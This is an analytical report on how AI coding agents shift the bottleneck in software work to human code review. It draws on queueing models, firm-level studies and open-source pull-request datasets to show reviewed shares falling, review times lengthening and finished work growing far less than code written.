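Raising arrivals from 7 changes a day to 9, an increase of less than a third, triples the delay. The team can clear a backlog only with its spare capacity, which falls from 3 changes a day to 1. With 7 arrivals a day, the team catches up fairly soon after a busy morning or one very long review. With 9, it takes much longer, and another busy morning may come first. With 11, the team never catches up, and after 20 working days it is about 20 changes behind, which is two days' work.

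If this team's volume rose 3.1-fold and its number of reviewers 1.5-fold, as at the company, it would receive nearly 22 changes a day instead of 7 but could review only 15, so the backlog would grow by almost seven a day. Without changing how they reviewed, the reviewers could keep up only if they had been using less than half their capacity at the start (1.5/3.1 ≈ 48%).

Review capacity is less fixed than this in practice, because people can take time from other work. If review took 10 to 15% of developers' hours before, as Monperrus estimates for large organisations, reviewing twice as many pull requests with the same care would take 20 to 30%. Much of the time agents saved on writing code would then be spent reviewing it.

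*How AI Changes DevOps Performance* (Alenezi, 2026) reports a similar result from a fuller simulation, of a team of eight developers who start a new change as soon as they finish the last. When AI-written code raised the number of changes, the time to deliver each one fell by 13% if reviewers had spare capacity. Otherwise it rose, and rose sharply once reviewers were fully occupied. The simulation relies on assumptions taken from earlier studies, so it supports the idea that review can become a bottleneck but doesn't show how often this happens in real teams.

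Unpredictable work can make queues longer even when the average task gets quicker, because an occasional long task holds up everything behind it. *Queue & AI* (Bartolucci and Vivo, 2026) gives an example of a task that takes an hour by hand. With AI, a person spends half an hour checking a draft, but 15% of the time an error slips through and later takes more than two hours to correct. The average falls to 51 minutes. But if one task arrives every two hours, the paper's formula gives an average wait of 42 minutes with AI and 33 without.

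The comparison reverses when the team is busy. If nine tasks arrive every ten hours, the average wait is about five hours by hand and three with AI, because saving nine minutes a task makes more difference when the team is close to its limit. By the break-even rule, an overloaded team benefits only if checking and expected repairs together take less human time than doing the work by hand.

### Where the extra changes went

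The company added reviewers, but He and colleagues conclude that it kept up with its pull requests mainly by letting some skip human review, rather than by reviewing faster.

The share of pull requests reviewed by a person fell from 89% to 68%. The share on which a person wrote at least one review comment fell from about 39% to 21%, while the share that a person approved without writing anything stayed at about half. The share that received an automated AI review rose from about 19% to 84%.

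Percentages of a fast-growing total are easy to misread. The table converts them to numbers, assuming that the starting shares held in early 2025.

| | For every 100 pull requests in early 2025 | The corresponding number in April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| All pull requests | 100 | 310 |
| A person reviewed with a comment | 39 | 65 |
| A person approved silently | 50 | 146 |
| No human review | 11 | 99 |

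People wrote comments on more pull requests than before. There were 1.5 times as many reviewers, and the average number of pull requests each commented on rose from 39 to about 43, while silent approvals per reviewer nearly doubled from 50 to 97. The median reviewer wrote comments in about three reviews a month throughout, but roughly doubled their silent approvals.

This looks like a fixed supply of careful attention spread over more code. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026), a paper on checking AI output in high-risk fields, sets out the general rule that if demand for review keeps growing faster than capacity, the backlog stays bounded only if the reviewed share falls in proportion to capacity divided by demand. By that rule, with 1.5 times the reviewers and 3.1 times the pull requests, the share of pull requests with a human comment would have fallen from 39% to 19%, and it actually fell to 21%. The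 share with any human review would have fallen from 89% to 43%, but it fell only to 68%, because people could approve without commenting much more often.

A reviewer may read a change carefully and still approve it silently, perhaps because they discussed it in person or an AI reviewer had already made the obvious comments. But if reviewers read no faster, doubling their silent approvals would have taken much more time, and the records don't show where that time came from. *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026), a study of heavily loaded reviewers at another company, warns of fatigue and of shallow or skipped reviews.

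Reading less can be a sensible response to a long queue. In the model by Bartolucci and Vivo, a reviewer glances at a draft, estimates the chance that it contains an error, and skips the full check if that chance is below

θ/(κK).

Here θ is the loss from delaying everything else in the queue during a review, κ is how quickly checking finds errors, and K is the loss from an error that gets through. A busier queue raises θ, so more drafts go unchecked. In their example, when risky drafts become more common, the threshold for checking a draft rises from an 11% chance of error to 33%. Reviewers then skip drafts they would have checked before, even though more of the drafts are faulty. The company's records fit this account but cannot confirm it, since they don't show how risky each reviewer thought a change was.

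None of these counts measures how much time people spent on review. As an illustration, suppose a review with a comment takes 20 minutes and a silent approval takes five. Applied to the table, those times give a total of 1,030 minutes of review in early 2025 and 2,030 in April 2026. Review time would have risen 31% per reviewer but fallen from about 10 minutes to 6.5 per pull request. If reviews also took longer in proportion to the size of the typical change, which grew by 65%, the time per pull request would be about 11 minutes and each reviewer's total would have doubled. So human review time per pull request may have fallen by about a third, or it may not have fallen at all.

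He and colleagues did not adjust the productivity gain for the change in review, because they wanted to measure the total effect of adopting AI, including the changes in process that came with it. The 1.46-fold figure is therefore the combined effect of AI coding and less human review. If the company had required a human comment on 39% of all pull requests, people would have had to comment on about 120 pull requests for every 65 they did comment on, and output might have risen more slowly.

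Late in the period, the company began letting AI review trigger automatic approval of some changes, a further step in the direction Monperrus recommends. The option is also becoming easier to use. GitHub announced in *Copilot code review can now approve pull requests* (2026) that administrators can let its AI reviewer approve changes, though the setting is off by default.

Anthropic has kept the final approval with people. Its *Bringing Code Review to Claude Code* reports that the company's code output per engineer grew 200% in a year and that review became a bottleneck. After Anthropic introduced its AI reviewer, the share of its pull requests that received substantive comments rose from 16% to 54%. The increase presumably comes largely from the AI's own comments, so it doesn't mean that people read more.

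Human review comments have become sparser elsewhere too. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined between 54,000 and 162,000 merged pull requests a quarter and found that human comments per thousand lines fell for both AI-written and other changes. People still reviewed about 80% of the changes that showed no trace of AI, and a count of reviewed changes alone would not have shown most of the decline in comments.

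### Longer waits for AI-written changes

After the order to double output, AI-labelled pull requests took about 20% longer to get from the first human review to merging than similar-sized pull requests by the same author in the same month. They also waited about 15% longer for that first review.

AI-labelled changes received about 9% more human comments but did not go through more rounds of review. He and colleagues conclude that reviewers were more engaged with these changes and that authors were not doing more repairs. Slower responses from authors could also explain the delay. An author with agents working on three other tasks may leave a reviewer's question until the afternoon, and that wait counts toward the measured time. The AI-labelled changes may also have been harder in ways their size doesn't show, so the delay isn't necessarily due to AI.

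Across the company, the time from first saved change to merge rose in 2025, until the slowest tenth of merged pull requests took at least 66 hours, and then fell in early 2026. Waits for pull requests that received a human comment also fell, but not to their earlier level. The slowest tenth of these took at least 63 hours before the increase in volume, 114 hours at the peak, and about 73 hours in 2026. Overall waits fell mainly because a smaller share of pull requests received a human comment.

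Reviewers' capacity had not caught up with the work, and the company was bypassing them for more of it. A manager watching only the overall figure could wrongly conclude that the bottleneck had gone.

### What revert rates miss

The rate at which developers reverted, or undid, merged changes stayed flat or fell slightly, and they reverted AI-labelled changes less often than others. The rate might have risen if less human review had let many more serious faults through. Because the company deploys its changes automatically, a sudden collapse in quality would probably have been visible.

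But developers can also correct a fault with a new change instead of reverting the old one. Suppose 30 of every 1,000 changes used to contain a serious fault, and developers reverted 20 and corrected the other ten. If faults doubled to 60 and developers still reverted 20, the revert rate would stay the same, but they would have 40 faults to correct instead of ten. Agents make such corrections easier to write, which gives developers less reason to revert.

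The 2.6-fold rise in bug-fix pull requests could be a sign of this, or developers may finally have had time for old bugs. He and colleagues checked whether the same author opened a bug fix in the same repository within seven days of a merged change. This happened 5.3 percentage points more often after AI-labelled changes than after others. But authors also opened a new feature 4.8 points more often, so they seem to have been busier in general. The difference between the two increases could easily be due to chance.

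That check is reassuring but coarse. A bug fix followed about 45% of all changes within a week, so most of those fixes were probably unrelated to the change before them. The check also misses faults that a colleague repaired.

Revert rates are an even weaker measure of slower damage. Code can work correctly and still be hard to change, and developers who approve it without comment may learn less about how it works. Either problem would take up human time months later. The changes with the least human review were also among the newest, so they had less time to cause problems before the records ended.

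## Code written and work finished at hundreds of firms

A company whose managers ask for twice as many pull requests may not be typical, and its records didn't show how many features or projects it finished. Chen and Stratton (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, followed hundreds of firms that took up AI tools at different times, and counted completed tasks and projects as well as code. (Fiona Chen, an economist at Harvard, is not the Chen of the OpenHands experiment.)

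Their numbers depend on the version of the paper. The 4 August 2026 version covers 718 firms and about 300 million work events from January 2021 to March 2026. The 14 November revision covers 655 firms, 720,542 engineers and 445 million events, and runs to August 2026 (summarised by Woodruff, 2026, in *Code Review Is the Bottleneck. That's the Good News*). The five extra months matter because agents were spreading quickly. They started 17% of the pull requests on GitHub in March 2026 and more than 40% in September, according to Rojas (2026) in *GitHub's own data shows coding agents opened 110 million pull requests*.

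### Comparing early and late adopters

The data come from Jellyfish, which sells software that shows firms what their engineering teams are doing. Jellyfish combines personnel records, calendars, code repositories, logs of AI use and issue trackers such as Jira. In Jira, an issue is a record of a single task, such as a bug to fix, and an epic is a whole project or feature. An issue counts as resolved once its code is in use, so Chen and Stratton could follow work from the first line of code to completion.

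Chen and Stratton used staggered difference-in-differences, comparing firms instead of individual developers. Before a firm buys an AI tool, it usually gathers information, gets security and legal approval, and runs a small trial. Some firms take much longer to do this than others. Chen and Stratton argue that the delay has little to do with how fast a firm is growing, so firms still waiting for approval can be used to estimate what would have happened without the tool at firms that already have it. That is plausible, but firms that are slow to approve a tool may be slow in other ways too. If their output was also growing more slowly for that reason, the method would overstate AI's effect.

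The August version estimates the effects of assistants and agents separately. Assistants suggest code as the developer types or answer questions in a chat.

| Change after a firm adopts the tool (August version) | Assistants | Agents |
|---|---|---|
| Lines of code added | +12%, not significant | +30% |
| Commits (saved changes) | +9% | +20% |
| Pull requests | +5%, not significant | +23% |
| Resolved issues and epics | Small rise, not significant | Small rise, not significant |

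The agents' effect on code is small compared with the doubling at the company that He and colleagues studied. One reason is that Chen and Stratton measured the effect of a firm adopting a tool, whether or not each developer used it. In an earlier analysis of Jellyfish data, they counted a firm as an adopter from the day it began using a business licence for Copilot or Cursor. If 40 of a firm's 100 developers use the tool and each opens 50% more pull requests, the firm's average rises by only 20%. The same averaging shrinks the measured rise in finished issues, so the gap between that rise and the rise in code is more informative than the size of either.

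### How much more work the firms finished

In the August version, the estimates for agents rule out a rise in finished work of more than 12%. A 10% rise would still fit the data, and that is almost half the increase in pull requests.

The November version does find a rise, of 13.7%, which Woodruff says the researchers call borderline.

| Change after a firm adopts agents | August version (data to March 2026) | November version (data to August 2026) |
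|---|---|---|
| Lines of code | +30% | +44% |
| Pull requests | +23% | +36% |
| Resolved issues | Not significant; more than 12% ruled out | +14%, borderline |

The later estimate is just above the upper limit in the earlier one. Agents may have become more useful between March and August, or the result may have changed because the set of firms did. In both versions, code grew at least two and a half times as much as finished work. In the November figures, each resolved issue took about 19% more pull requests and 27% more lines of code than before.

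These results also roughly indicate whether supervising agents saves time overall. If the same engineers at a firm work the same hours and resolve 13.7% more issues, the total human time per issue falls by 12%, including directing agents, reviewing, repairing, meetings and work that AI doesn't touch. On the August version's figures, the saving would be at most 11%.

The assumption about staff is the weak part. Chen and Stratton found no significant effect of agents on employment, and their August estimate for total staff is precise enough to rule out a fall of more than 2.9%. For engineers, though, it rules out only falls of more than 13.8%. The data therefore don't rule out a real saving, such as firms finishing the same amount of work with 10% fewer engineers. Staff numbers also don't show whether people worked longer hours, and there were some signs of that at the single company.

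Counting issues could also miss a gain if people put more work into each one. To check this, Chen and Stratton used machine learning to predict how long an engineer would need to resolve each issue. The average didn't change, so the issues probably hadn't grown. This check doesn't show whether people resolved them better, for instance with more tests. The count also leaves out small improvements that people make with an agent without writing an issue, and task substitution probably makes those more common.

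### Longer reviews and more corrections

Chen and Stratton attribute the gap between code written and work finished to code review. Pipeline Mag's *Coding Agents Write More Code, but Reviewers Keep Sending It Back* (2026), an AI-written article, gives their figures from the August version. After firms adopted agents, average review time rose by 49% and comments per pull request by 35%. The share of pull requests on which a reviewer asked for changes rose from 13% to about 25%. The size of pull requests did not change significantly.

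Here is what the last two rises mean together, for a team that used to open 100 pull requests in a given period.

| | Before agents | After |
|---|---|---|
| Pull requests opened | 100 | 123 |
| Reviewer asked for changes | 13 | 31 |
| No changes requested | 87 | 92 |

The number that passed review without a request for changes rose by only about 6%, so the team had more than twice as many corrections to make. Authors presumably fixed and merged much of the code that needed correcting, so the 6% figure alone doesn't explain why finished work barely grew.

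Review time here is elapsed time, which can include hours when nobody was looking at the change, so the 49% does not measure extra time spent reading. LinearB, another company that sells engineering analytics, likewise defines "pickup time" as how long a pull request waits before someone starts to review it.

In the November version, Woodruff reports that the time from opening a pull request to its approval rose by 56.1%. The wait for a reviewer grew by 59.9%, and the "active review" that followed grew by 58.5%. Active review probably runs from the reviewer's first action to the approval, so it includes hours when the reviewer was waiting for the author. The total rose by less than either of its parts, which could not happen if all three averages covered the same pull requests and used the same method. Still, the two figures suggest that both the wait for a reviewer and the exchanges after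 it got longer.

### Too many changes or worse drafts

In Chen and Stratton's model of software production, AI affects both how many drafts people produce and how good they are. Either effect can make review the limit on output.

| | Hours to write a change | Hours to review it | Finished changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before agents | 6 | 2 | 12.5 |
| Agents halve writing time; nobody changes jobs | 3 | 2 | 12.5 |
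| The same, but some people move from writing to review | 3 | 2 | 20 |
| As above, but worse drafts double review time | 3 | 4 | 14.3 |

At the start, the team spends 75 hours writing and 25 reviewing. When agents halve the writing time, those 75 hours produce 25 drafts, but the reviewers can still handle only 12.5. The team can fix this by moving 15 hours from writing to review, which raises its output by 60%. If the drafts are also worse, even the best division of hours gives only 14% more than before. (The numbers are chosen to come out near the November estimate.)

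Adding reviewers helps if the only problem is the number of changes, but if the drafts are worse, Chen and Stratton write, relief "would require improvements in the technology itself". Developers could also check agents' code more carefully before asking for a review, as Woodruff recommends, though this saves time only if they find the faults faster than the reviewer would.

Pull requests stayed the same size, so longer changes are unlikely to explain the extra comments on each one. Pipeline Mag concludes from this that reviewers were "not simply reading more" and that the drafts got worse. But there were 23% more pull requests, which means 23% more to read, so volume could be a problem as well.

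The longer review times fit both explanations. The share of workers who did reviews rose by 14% after firms adopted agents, so if the workforce stayed the same size, each reviewer had about 8% more pull requests. In the simple queueing model from the previous section, that small increase would lengthen reviews by 49% if reviewers had already been using about 80% of their available review time. Corrections could also explain the whole increase if a change that a reviewer sends back takes almost ten times as long to approve as one that goes straight through. This is also plausible if, for example, a quick approval takes an hour and a correction waits until the next day.

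The rise in requests for changes is better evidence of worse drafts. If reviewers had too much to read but the drafts were as good as before, they would probably ask for fewer changes on each one. Reviewers at the company in the previous section doubled their silent approvals, but here reviewers sent back nearly twice the share of pull requests. If they still sent back only 13 of the original 100, they must have sent back about 18 of the 23 additional ones. More likely, agents also wrote many of the changes that people used to write by hand, and reviewers sent back more of those too.

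Or reviewers may have become stricter. A junior engineer told Chen and Stratton that new rules required a senior engineer to approve AI-generated code after such code had caused outages. Rules like these raise the number of corrections even if the average draft is no worse. The outages suggest that quality was part of the problem at that firm, but this is one account among 21 interviews.

The increase in comments is harder to interpret because AI review tools wrote 23.3% of review comments by March 2026. If the 35% rise includes those comments, and the tools wrote none before, people wrote only about 4% more comments on each pull request. But the tools can't explain all of the 12-percentage-point rise in the share of pull requests with requests for changes, because they appeared on only 10.8% of pull requests.

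After merging, however, agents' code needed no more follow-up work per line than human code, according to *Not All Agents Are Equal* (2026), which compared pull requests by five coding agents with human ones in popular open-source projects. The differences between agents were larger than the difference between agents and people. Compared with human changes, the odds that someone later reverted a change were half as high for the best agent and 31% higher for the worst. Similarly, Woodruff found no significant change in bug reports per developer in the November data.

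Neither finding shows that the drafts were good, since reviewers may have caught the faults before merging. Woodruff takes this view, and withdrew an earlier claim that most teams respond to more code by approving it without proper review. Woodruff also notes that a count of bug reports can miss serious failures, and firms that pay for engineering analytics may be more disciplined than most. The firms in this study seem to have given up speed to protect quality, while the company ordered to double its output let more code through with less review.

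### Who can do the reviewing

Woodruff reports that Chen and Stratton estimate a 22.7% fall in coding labour and a 43.4% rise in review labour after firms adopted agents. If the total of the two stayed the same, review's share rose from about a third to about half. Both shares are far higher than the 10 to 15% of working hours that Monperrus gives for code review in large organisations, so the two sources probably don't measure the same thing. Nobody timed the reviewers, and part of the gap may be because the model divides work only between coding and review.

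A firm can do this only to a limited extent. In the November data, people who already knew the code did 82.8% of reviews, so a new employee or a developer from another team can't simply take over half of a busy reviewer's queue. The junior engineer's project had one senior engineer who could approve changes and looked at the junior's work about once a week. Such a project gains very little from an agent that writes the next change in an hour instead of a day.

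Chen and Stratton also used their model to project output to 2031. If review keeps improving at its current pace, output rises by 57.8% and then levels off. If review speeds up as fast as coding does, output rises by 341.4%. Both projections depend on the structure of the model, and agents could change a lot in five years, as they did between the two versions of the paper. The gap between the projections is more informative than either number because it comes entirely from how fast people or software can check the work.

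Woodruff worries that firms will respond to this gap by making review look faster, for example by approving more changes automatically. That would shorten the time to approval, but so would giving reviewers better tests and smaller changes to read.

### From lines of code to releases

In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) looked for the same gap among individual developers. They combined public GitHub records with Microsoft's internal data on who used which AI tools, for more than 100,000 developers between 2022 and 2026. They counted releases, the finished versions of a program that a project publishes, instead of issues.

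The study covers three generations of tools. The first is autocomplete, such as the original GitHub Copilot. The second is what the researchers call sync agents, such as Claude Code on the developer's own computer, which write and edit code while the developer works with them. The third is async agents, such as Codex running remotely, which are background agents because they take a task and work on it alone.

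By 2025, so many developers used AI privately that it was hard to find any who didn't. Demirer and colleagues therefore compared each adopter with a similar developer in the same calendar week one year earlier. They matched each pair on activity over the previous 12 weeks and on the day of adoption. They included that day because people often try a new tool at the start of a burst of work, and the burst would otherwise look like an effect of the tool.

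In a comparison across years, other changes on GitHub can look like effects of AI. To check for this, the researchers applied the same method to developers who adopted coding tools without AI. They also confirmed that adopters and their matches had followed similar trends before adoption, and that the effects grew when companies launched better models.

Here is the paper's estimate, in the version of 27 May 2026, of the combined effect of adopting all three generations.

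| Measure | Multiple of the level without AI |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 |
| Files changed | 3.9 |
| Commits | 2.8 |
| Pull requests | 2.5 |
| Repositories worked on | 1.5 |
| Releases | 1.3 |

The gain shrinks at every step towards a finished product. A developer who wrote 1,000 lines a month and published ten releases a year would now write about 17,000 lines a month and publish 13 releases a year.

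Published summaries of this study give different figures, mostly because some describe one tool and others describe all three combined. Quartz (2026) contrasts a 741% increase in lines of code with a 20% increase in releases. Both figures are for sync agents alone, which also raised pull requests by 65%. Autocomplete alone raised lines of code by 228%, commits by 36% and releases by 10%. Eastwood, in *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?*, gives combined increases of 180% for coding activity, 50% for projects and 30% for releases. The 30% is the sum of the increases for autocomplete and sync agents. Pipeline Mag cites more than 500,000 developers and reports gains of 240% for commits and 80% for projects, but neither gain matches the May version.

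All these effects are much larger than those Chen and Stratton found. Demirer and colleagues measured people who had started using a tool, and the effects were larger for less active developers. A hobbyist who goes from two commits a month to six has tripled their output, but four extra commits would barely change a firm's total. The two studies' results are closer for finished work, where one finds a 30% rise in releases and the other a rise of at most 12 to 14% in issues.

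### What an elasticity of 0.25 means

Demirer and colleagues explain the shrinking gains with a model in which each stage combines the output of the previous stage with human effort. For example, a person has to turn code into a sensible pull request, and a reviewer has to check it. The elasticity of substitution measures how easily more of one input can make up for a shortage of the other. Formally, it is the percentage by which people increase the AI output they use per hour of human effort when AI output becomes 1% cheaper relative to that effort.

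An elasticity of zero means the two inputs are needed in a fixed ratio. For example, if every change needs exactly one review, extra changes are useless without extra reviews. At a very high elasticity, one input can replace the other almost completely. The paper's estimate is 0.25, which is close to a fixed ratio.

The consequences are easiest to see with a single stage where code, X, and human effort, H, start at 1 and matter equally. With an elasticity of 0.25, output is

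Y = (½X⁻³ + ½H⁻³)^(−1/3).

The exponent −3 is (0.25 − 1)/0.25. The table holds human effort at 1 and compares the result with √(X × H), the output when the elasticity is 1.

| Code multiplied by | Output, elasticity 1 | Output, elasticity 0.25 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.41 | 1.21 |
| 8 | 2.83 | 1.26 |
| 17.3 | 4.16 | 1.26 |
| Unlimited | No limit | 1.26 |

With the lower elasticity, doubling the code provides most of the possible gain in output, and no amount of code raises output by more than 26%. Once code has grown tenfold, doubling it again adds almost nothing, but 10% more human effort adds nearly 10% to output.

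The paper's own model has several stages, and agents also help at later ones, for example by preparing whole pull requests. Releases can therefore rise by more than help at a single stage would allow.

Estimates of AI's value depend heavily on the elasticity chosen. In Kwa's calculation for AI research, which has an elasticity of 1, eight times as much code makes researchers' output 2.8 times as valuable. With an elasticity of 0.25 and the same equal weights, the output would be 1.26 times as valuable. Research may be more flexible than publishing software, since a researcher who can code eight times faster can choose experiments that need a lot of code and little else.

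Demirer and colleagues inferred the 0.25 from how quickly the gains shrink from one stage to the next, so anything else that shrinks them will look like a shortage of human effort. Verbose code could be one such cause. If agents write three lines where a person would write one, two thirds of those lines would not count as gains at the next stage, even with unlimited reviewers. Verbosity affects the step from lines to commits most, which is also where the gains drop most.

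Releases have the opposite problem, because they can grow without becoming more frequent. A project that publishes a new version every month will still have 12 releases a year if it doubles the features in each one. The 30% rise could therefore understate how much more software people finished. This objection applies less to the issues Chen and Stratton studied, because they checked the predicted size of each one. They found an even smaller rise.

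Some of the gap may also close with time. Quartz notes that code can take weeks or months to reach users, and async agents became widely available only in mid-2025. DX's *Five studies that are changing how I think about AI* leaves open whether the fall-off is a basic limit of software engineering or a sign that organisations haven't yet adapted to agents. The rise in finished issues between the two versions of Chen and Stratton's paper is some evidence of adaptation, or of better agents. But the amount of code written also rose, and finished work did not catch up with it.

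### New apps without more users

Demirer and colleagues also counted new applications in the Apple App Store, the Google Play Store, the Chrome Web Store and SourceForge, an older site for downloading software. From mid-2025, the number of new applications rose sharply in the Apple and Chrome stores, rose more mildly on Google Play and changed little on SourceForge.

Total use of new applications in their first three months did not go up in any of the four, judging by downloads or the number of ratings. The share that failed to reach even a modest audience grew. Each niche app may suit its few users better than a popular one would, but the researchers found little support for this.

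Either the additional apps are mostly poor, or people need time to discover them, and the data can't separate the two. If the apps are poor, the hours people spent directing agents to build them were largely wasted. The app store figures also leave out software that firms write for their own use or sell to other businesses, such as a tool that saves 50 accountants an hour a week.

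## Human review of agents' pull requests in open-source projects

Open-source projects review code in public, so anyone can see who commented on a pull request, what they wrote, and when someone merged or closed it. Several research groups have used these records to study how much attention people give to agents' code, and their results seem to conflict. One study found that most agents' pull requests drew no recorded response, while another found that people now review almost nine in ten of those that get merged.

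### What the AIDev dataset records

Most of this research uses AIDev, a dataset that Li, Zhang and Hassan describe in *AIDev* (2026). It lists 932,791 pull requests that five agents (Codex, Copilot, Cursor, Claude Code and Devin) had opened on GitHub by 1 August 2025. It also includes the discussion of 33,596 of these pull requests, which come from 2,807 repositories with more than 100 stars (GitHub users star projects they like or want to find again).

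The discussion consists of general comments, formal reviews that approve a change or ask for corrections, and inline comments on particular lines of code. Like company records, these don't show when someone reads code without commenting. Some of that reading may happen before the pull request exists, for example if a developer checks the agent's code first.

Written comments are also a poor measure of reviewers' attention, because most are short. The median inline comment by a person in AIDev is 11 words long, and 24% have five words or fewer, according to *Beyond Lexical Metrics* (2026).

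The dataset also draws heavily on one agent and a few repositories. *Security in the Age of AI Teammates* (2026) reports that Codex opened 21,799 of the 33,596 pull requests, so an average over all of them mostly describes Codex. *CodeHealth Predicts the Token Cost of Agentic Code Review* (2026) drew its sample from 19,403 AIDev pull requests, of which one repository supplied 39.3% and two supplied 57.5%. Another 474 repositories supplied one each.

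### The 61% with no recorded review

Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues (2026), in *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For*, sorted the 33,596 pull requests by who had commented on them.

| Who commented | Pull requests | Share of all | Share of those with a comment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 20,621 | 61.4% | |
| Only AI agents | 7,625 | 22.7% | 58.8% |
| Only people | 1,316 | 3.9% | 10.1% |
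| Both | 4,034 | 12.0% | 31.1% |

(The paper's text gives 40.34% for the last group, but its own counts give 31.1%.)

Duma and colleagues treat a pull request without comments as unreviewed, even if someone approved it silently. Their total of 39,122 comments matches the number of general comments in AIDev, so they probably left out formal reviews and inline comments. This seems to make little difference to the result. Russo (2026), in *For Coding Agents, the Repository Matters*, counted both reviews and comments and found that 39.7% of the same pull requests received at least one from an account other than the author's, close to the 38.6% in the table.

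People commented on 15.9% of the agents' pull requests. In repositories where the dataset also had human-written pull requests, people took part in discussing the two kinds at nearly the same rate, 30.1% for the agents' and 30.8% for the human-written ones. In the remaining repositories, the counts imply that people commented on about 10% of the agents' pull requests. The dataset has no human-written pull requests from those repositories, so it can't show whether people there were ignoring agents in particular or rarely commented on any pull request.

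Duma and colleagues used text rules to sort the 11,118 human comments on agents' pull requests. About 28% were steering, or instructions to an AI agent, such as asking Copilot to fix a failing test. Another 7% were commands to other automated tools. They counted the remaining 65% as human review, but this group includes anything that didn't match the other rules, such as "thanks" or "LGTM" (looks good to me), so the share of comments that judged the code must be lower.

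Steering is part of directing the agent, even though it happens in the review thread, so counting it as review overstates how much people check agents' code. In the repositories with both agent and human pull requests, people wrote 0.66 comments per agent pull request and 0.79 per human one, a fairly small difference. Without steering and commands, the figures are 0.43 and 0.74, or about 40% fewer review comments per agent pull request.

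### Why a later study found 12%

*3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (Agarwal, Miller and colleagues, 2026) followed 2,860 repositories until February 2026. The share of merged agent pull requests with no human review fell from over 50% in mid-2025 to about 12%. The share for human-written pull requests stayed at about 14%.

Agarwal's 12% and Duma's 61% are not comparable, because a pull request reviewed only by an AI agent counts as reviewed in Duma's figure and as unreviewed in Agarwal's. Duma's most comparable figure is the 84% of pull requests on which no person commented.

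Timing probably explains much of the gap. AIDev ends in mid-2025, when most agents' pull requests in the Agarwal sample also went unreviewed. Agarwal and colleagues also counted only merged pull requests, and only from repositories that had received at least one pull request from an agent and one from a person between May and November 2025. The second restriction excludes projects where an agent opens every pull request and there may be nobody else to review them.

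Results also depend on whether each pull request or each project counts equally. Suppose one project merges 900 agent pull requests without review, and nine others merge ten each and review them all. Then 91% of the 990 pull requests have no review, but the average share unreviewed per project is 10%, and the median is zero.

The real data show the same effect. Dao and colleagues counted every AIDev pull request equally and found that 28.3% were merged within a minute. Russo used at most the 200 latest agent pull requests from each repository, and only from projects that also had human-written ones. Of those that had closed, 14.8% were merged within two minutes. In the Agarwal data, the median project left almost none of its agents' pull requests unreviewed in any month, even when the overall unreviewed rate was above 50%.

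A few very active contributors can distort the results. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* found that, in the open-source AI projects it examined, the share of pull requests reviewed by people was typically 8.1 percentage points lower for AI-written pull requests than for others. The gap disappeared when each contributor was weighted equally.

The share of repositories that merged all their agents' pull requests without review also fell, from 34% in May 2025 to 13% in February 2026, so a few large projects don't account for all of the fall to 12%. Some of this may be due to more careful projects starting to use agents later, rather than early ones changing their habits. By contrast, human review coverage fell at the company that set out to double its pull requests.

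### Who counts as a reviewer

A pull request counts as reviewed in the Agarwal data even if the only person in the discussion is the developer who started the agent, which was common. The table shows the average project over the whole period, including the early months when many agents' pull requests had no review.

| People in the discussion | Agents' pull requests | Human-written pull requests |
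|---|---|---|
| None | 34.5% | 30.5% |
| Only the author, or the developer who started the agent | 40.1% | 21.5% |
| One other person | 4.6% | 18.7% |
| Several people | 20.8% | 29.3% |

The share of agents' pull requests in which a person other than the author took part depends on who counts as the author. It is 65.5% if the agent is the author, because the developer who started it then counts as an independent reader, and 25.4% if the developer is the author and the agent is a tool. The share for human-written pull requests is 48%. Agarwal and colleagues consider both ways of counting defensible.

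The second reading is more useful for working out whose time agents take. The person who delegated the task does most of the visible checking and also gains from the work. Colleagues spend less time on review, but fewer of them learn how the code works.

People may also give less attention to each change as they review more of them. By June 2026, human comments per thousand lines in the projects covered by *Comprehension Audits* had fallen to 36% of their early-2024 level for AI-written pull requests and to 46% for other pull requests.

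*Habituation at the Gate* (2026) followed 400 people through 11,429 reviews of agents' pull requests. As the reviewers gained experience, their approval rate rose by 14.5 percentage points, the effort they put into inline comments fell by 22%, and review latency rose about 3.5-fold. Approval of human-written pull requests fell in the same repositories over the same period, so reviewers hadn't become more lenient in general. The paper suggests that reviewers were getting used to agents' code and inspecting it less. They may also have learned which agents and tasks they could trust, in which case less checking would be sensible. The rise in latency doesn't show whether reviewers checked less carefully, because latency includes time spent waiting as well as reviewing.

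There is little evidence so far that agents' merged code contains more bugs than people's. *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (Mazloomzadeh, Morovati and Khomh, 2026) compared 2,275 merged pull requests by agents with 2,275 by people in popular Python projects. The agents' changes were about as likely as people's to introduce bugs, or less likely, and most of the differences were not statistically significant. But the agents mostly did repetitive, well-defined tasks, so this doesn't show that light review would be safe for harder ones.

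### Faster merges and longer discussions

Agents' pull requests merge faster than human-written ones. In the Agarwal data, the median time to merge rose from about 20 minutes in May 2025 to two or three hours in early 2026 for agents' pull requests, and from about five hours to eight for human-written ones. Yet *Human-AI Synergy in Agentic Code Review* (Zhong, Noei and colleagues, 2026) reports that reviewers exchange 11.8% more rounds on AI-written code than on human-written code, which should slow merging.

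A "round" in that study is one comment in an inline conversation about a particular piece of code. Conversations that a person started about human-written code averaged 1.76 comments, so an 11.8% increase puts the average for agents' code at about 1.97, or roughly one extra comment for every five conversations. Agents wrote some of these comments, replying in about two thirds of the conversations, so people's own effort may have risen by less than 11.8% or not at all.

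This average excludes pull requests without inline comments, but the median time to merge includes them. For example, a developer might merge 55 of an agent's 100 pull requests after two minutes without comment, and the other 45 after a day and a long discussion. The median time to merge would be two minutes, but all the conversations would come from the 45 that took a day.

In the AIDev records, Russo found that 57.7% of the agents' merged pull requests were merged within six minutes, but those with a review or comment took a median of 2.2 hours to merge. Dao and colleagues found that pull requests merged within a minute were smaller than the rest, with a median of 68 changed lines against 104, and touched critical configuration files less often (7.1% against 18.4%).

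Nearly all the instant merges came from Codex. The table combines the Dao figures with those in *How AI Coding Agents Communicate* (Watanabe, Tsuchida and colleagues, 2026).

| Agent | Merged | Median time until merged or closed | Merged within a minute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Codex | 82.6% | About 1 minute | 42.9% |
| Cursor | 65.2% | 54 minutes | Not reported |
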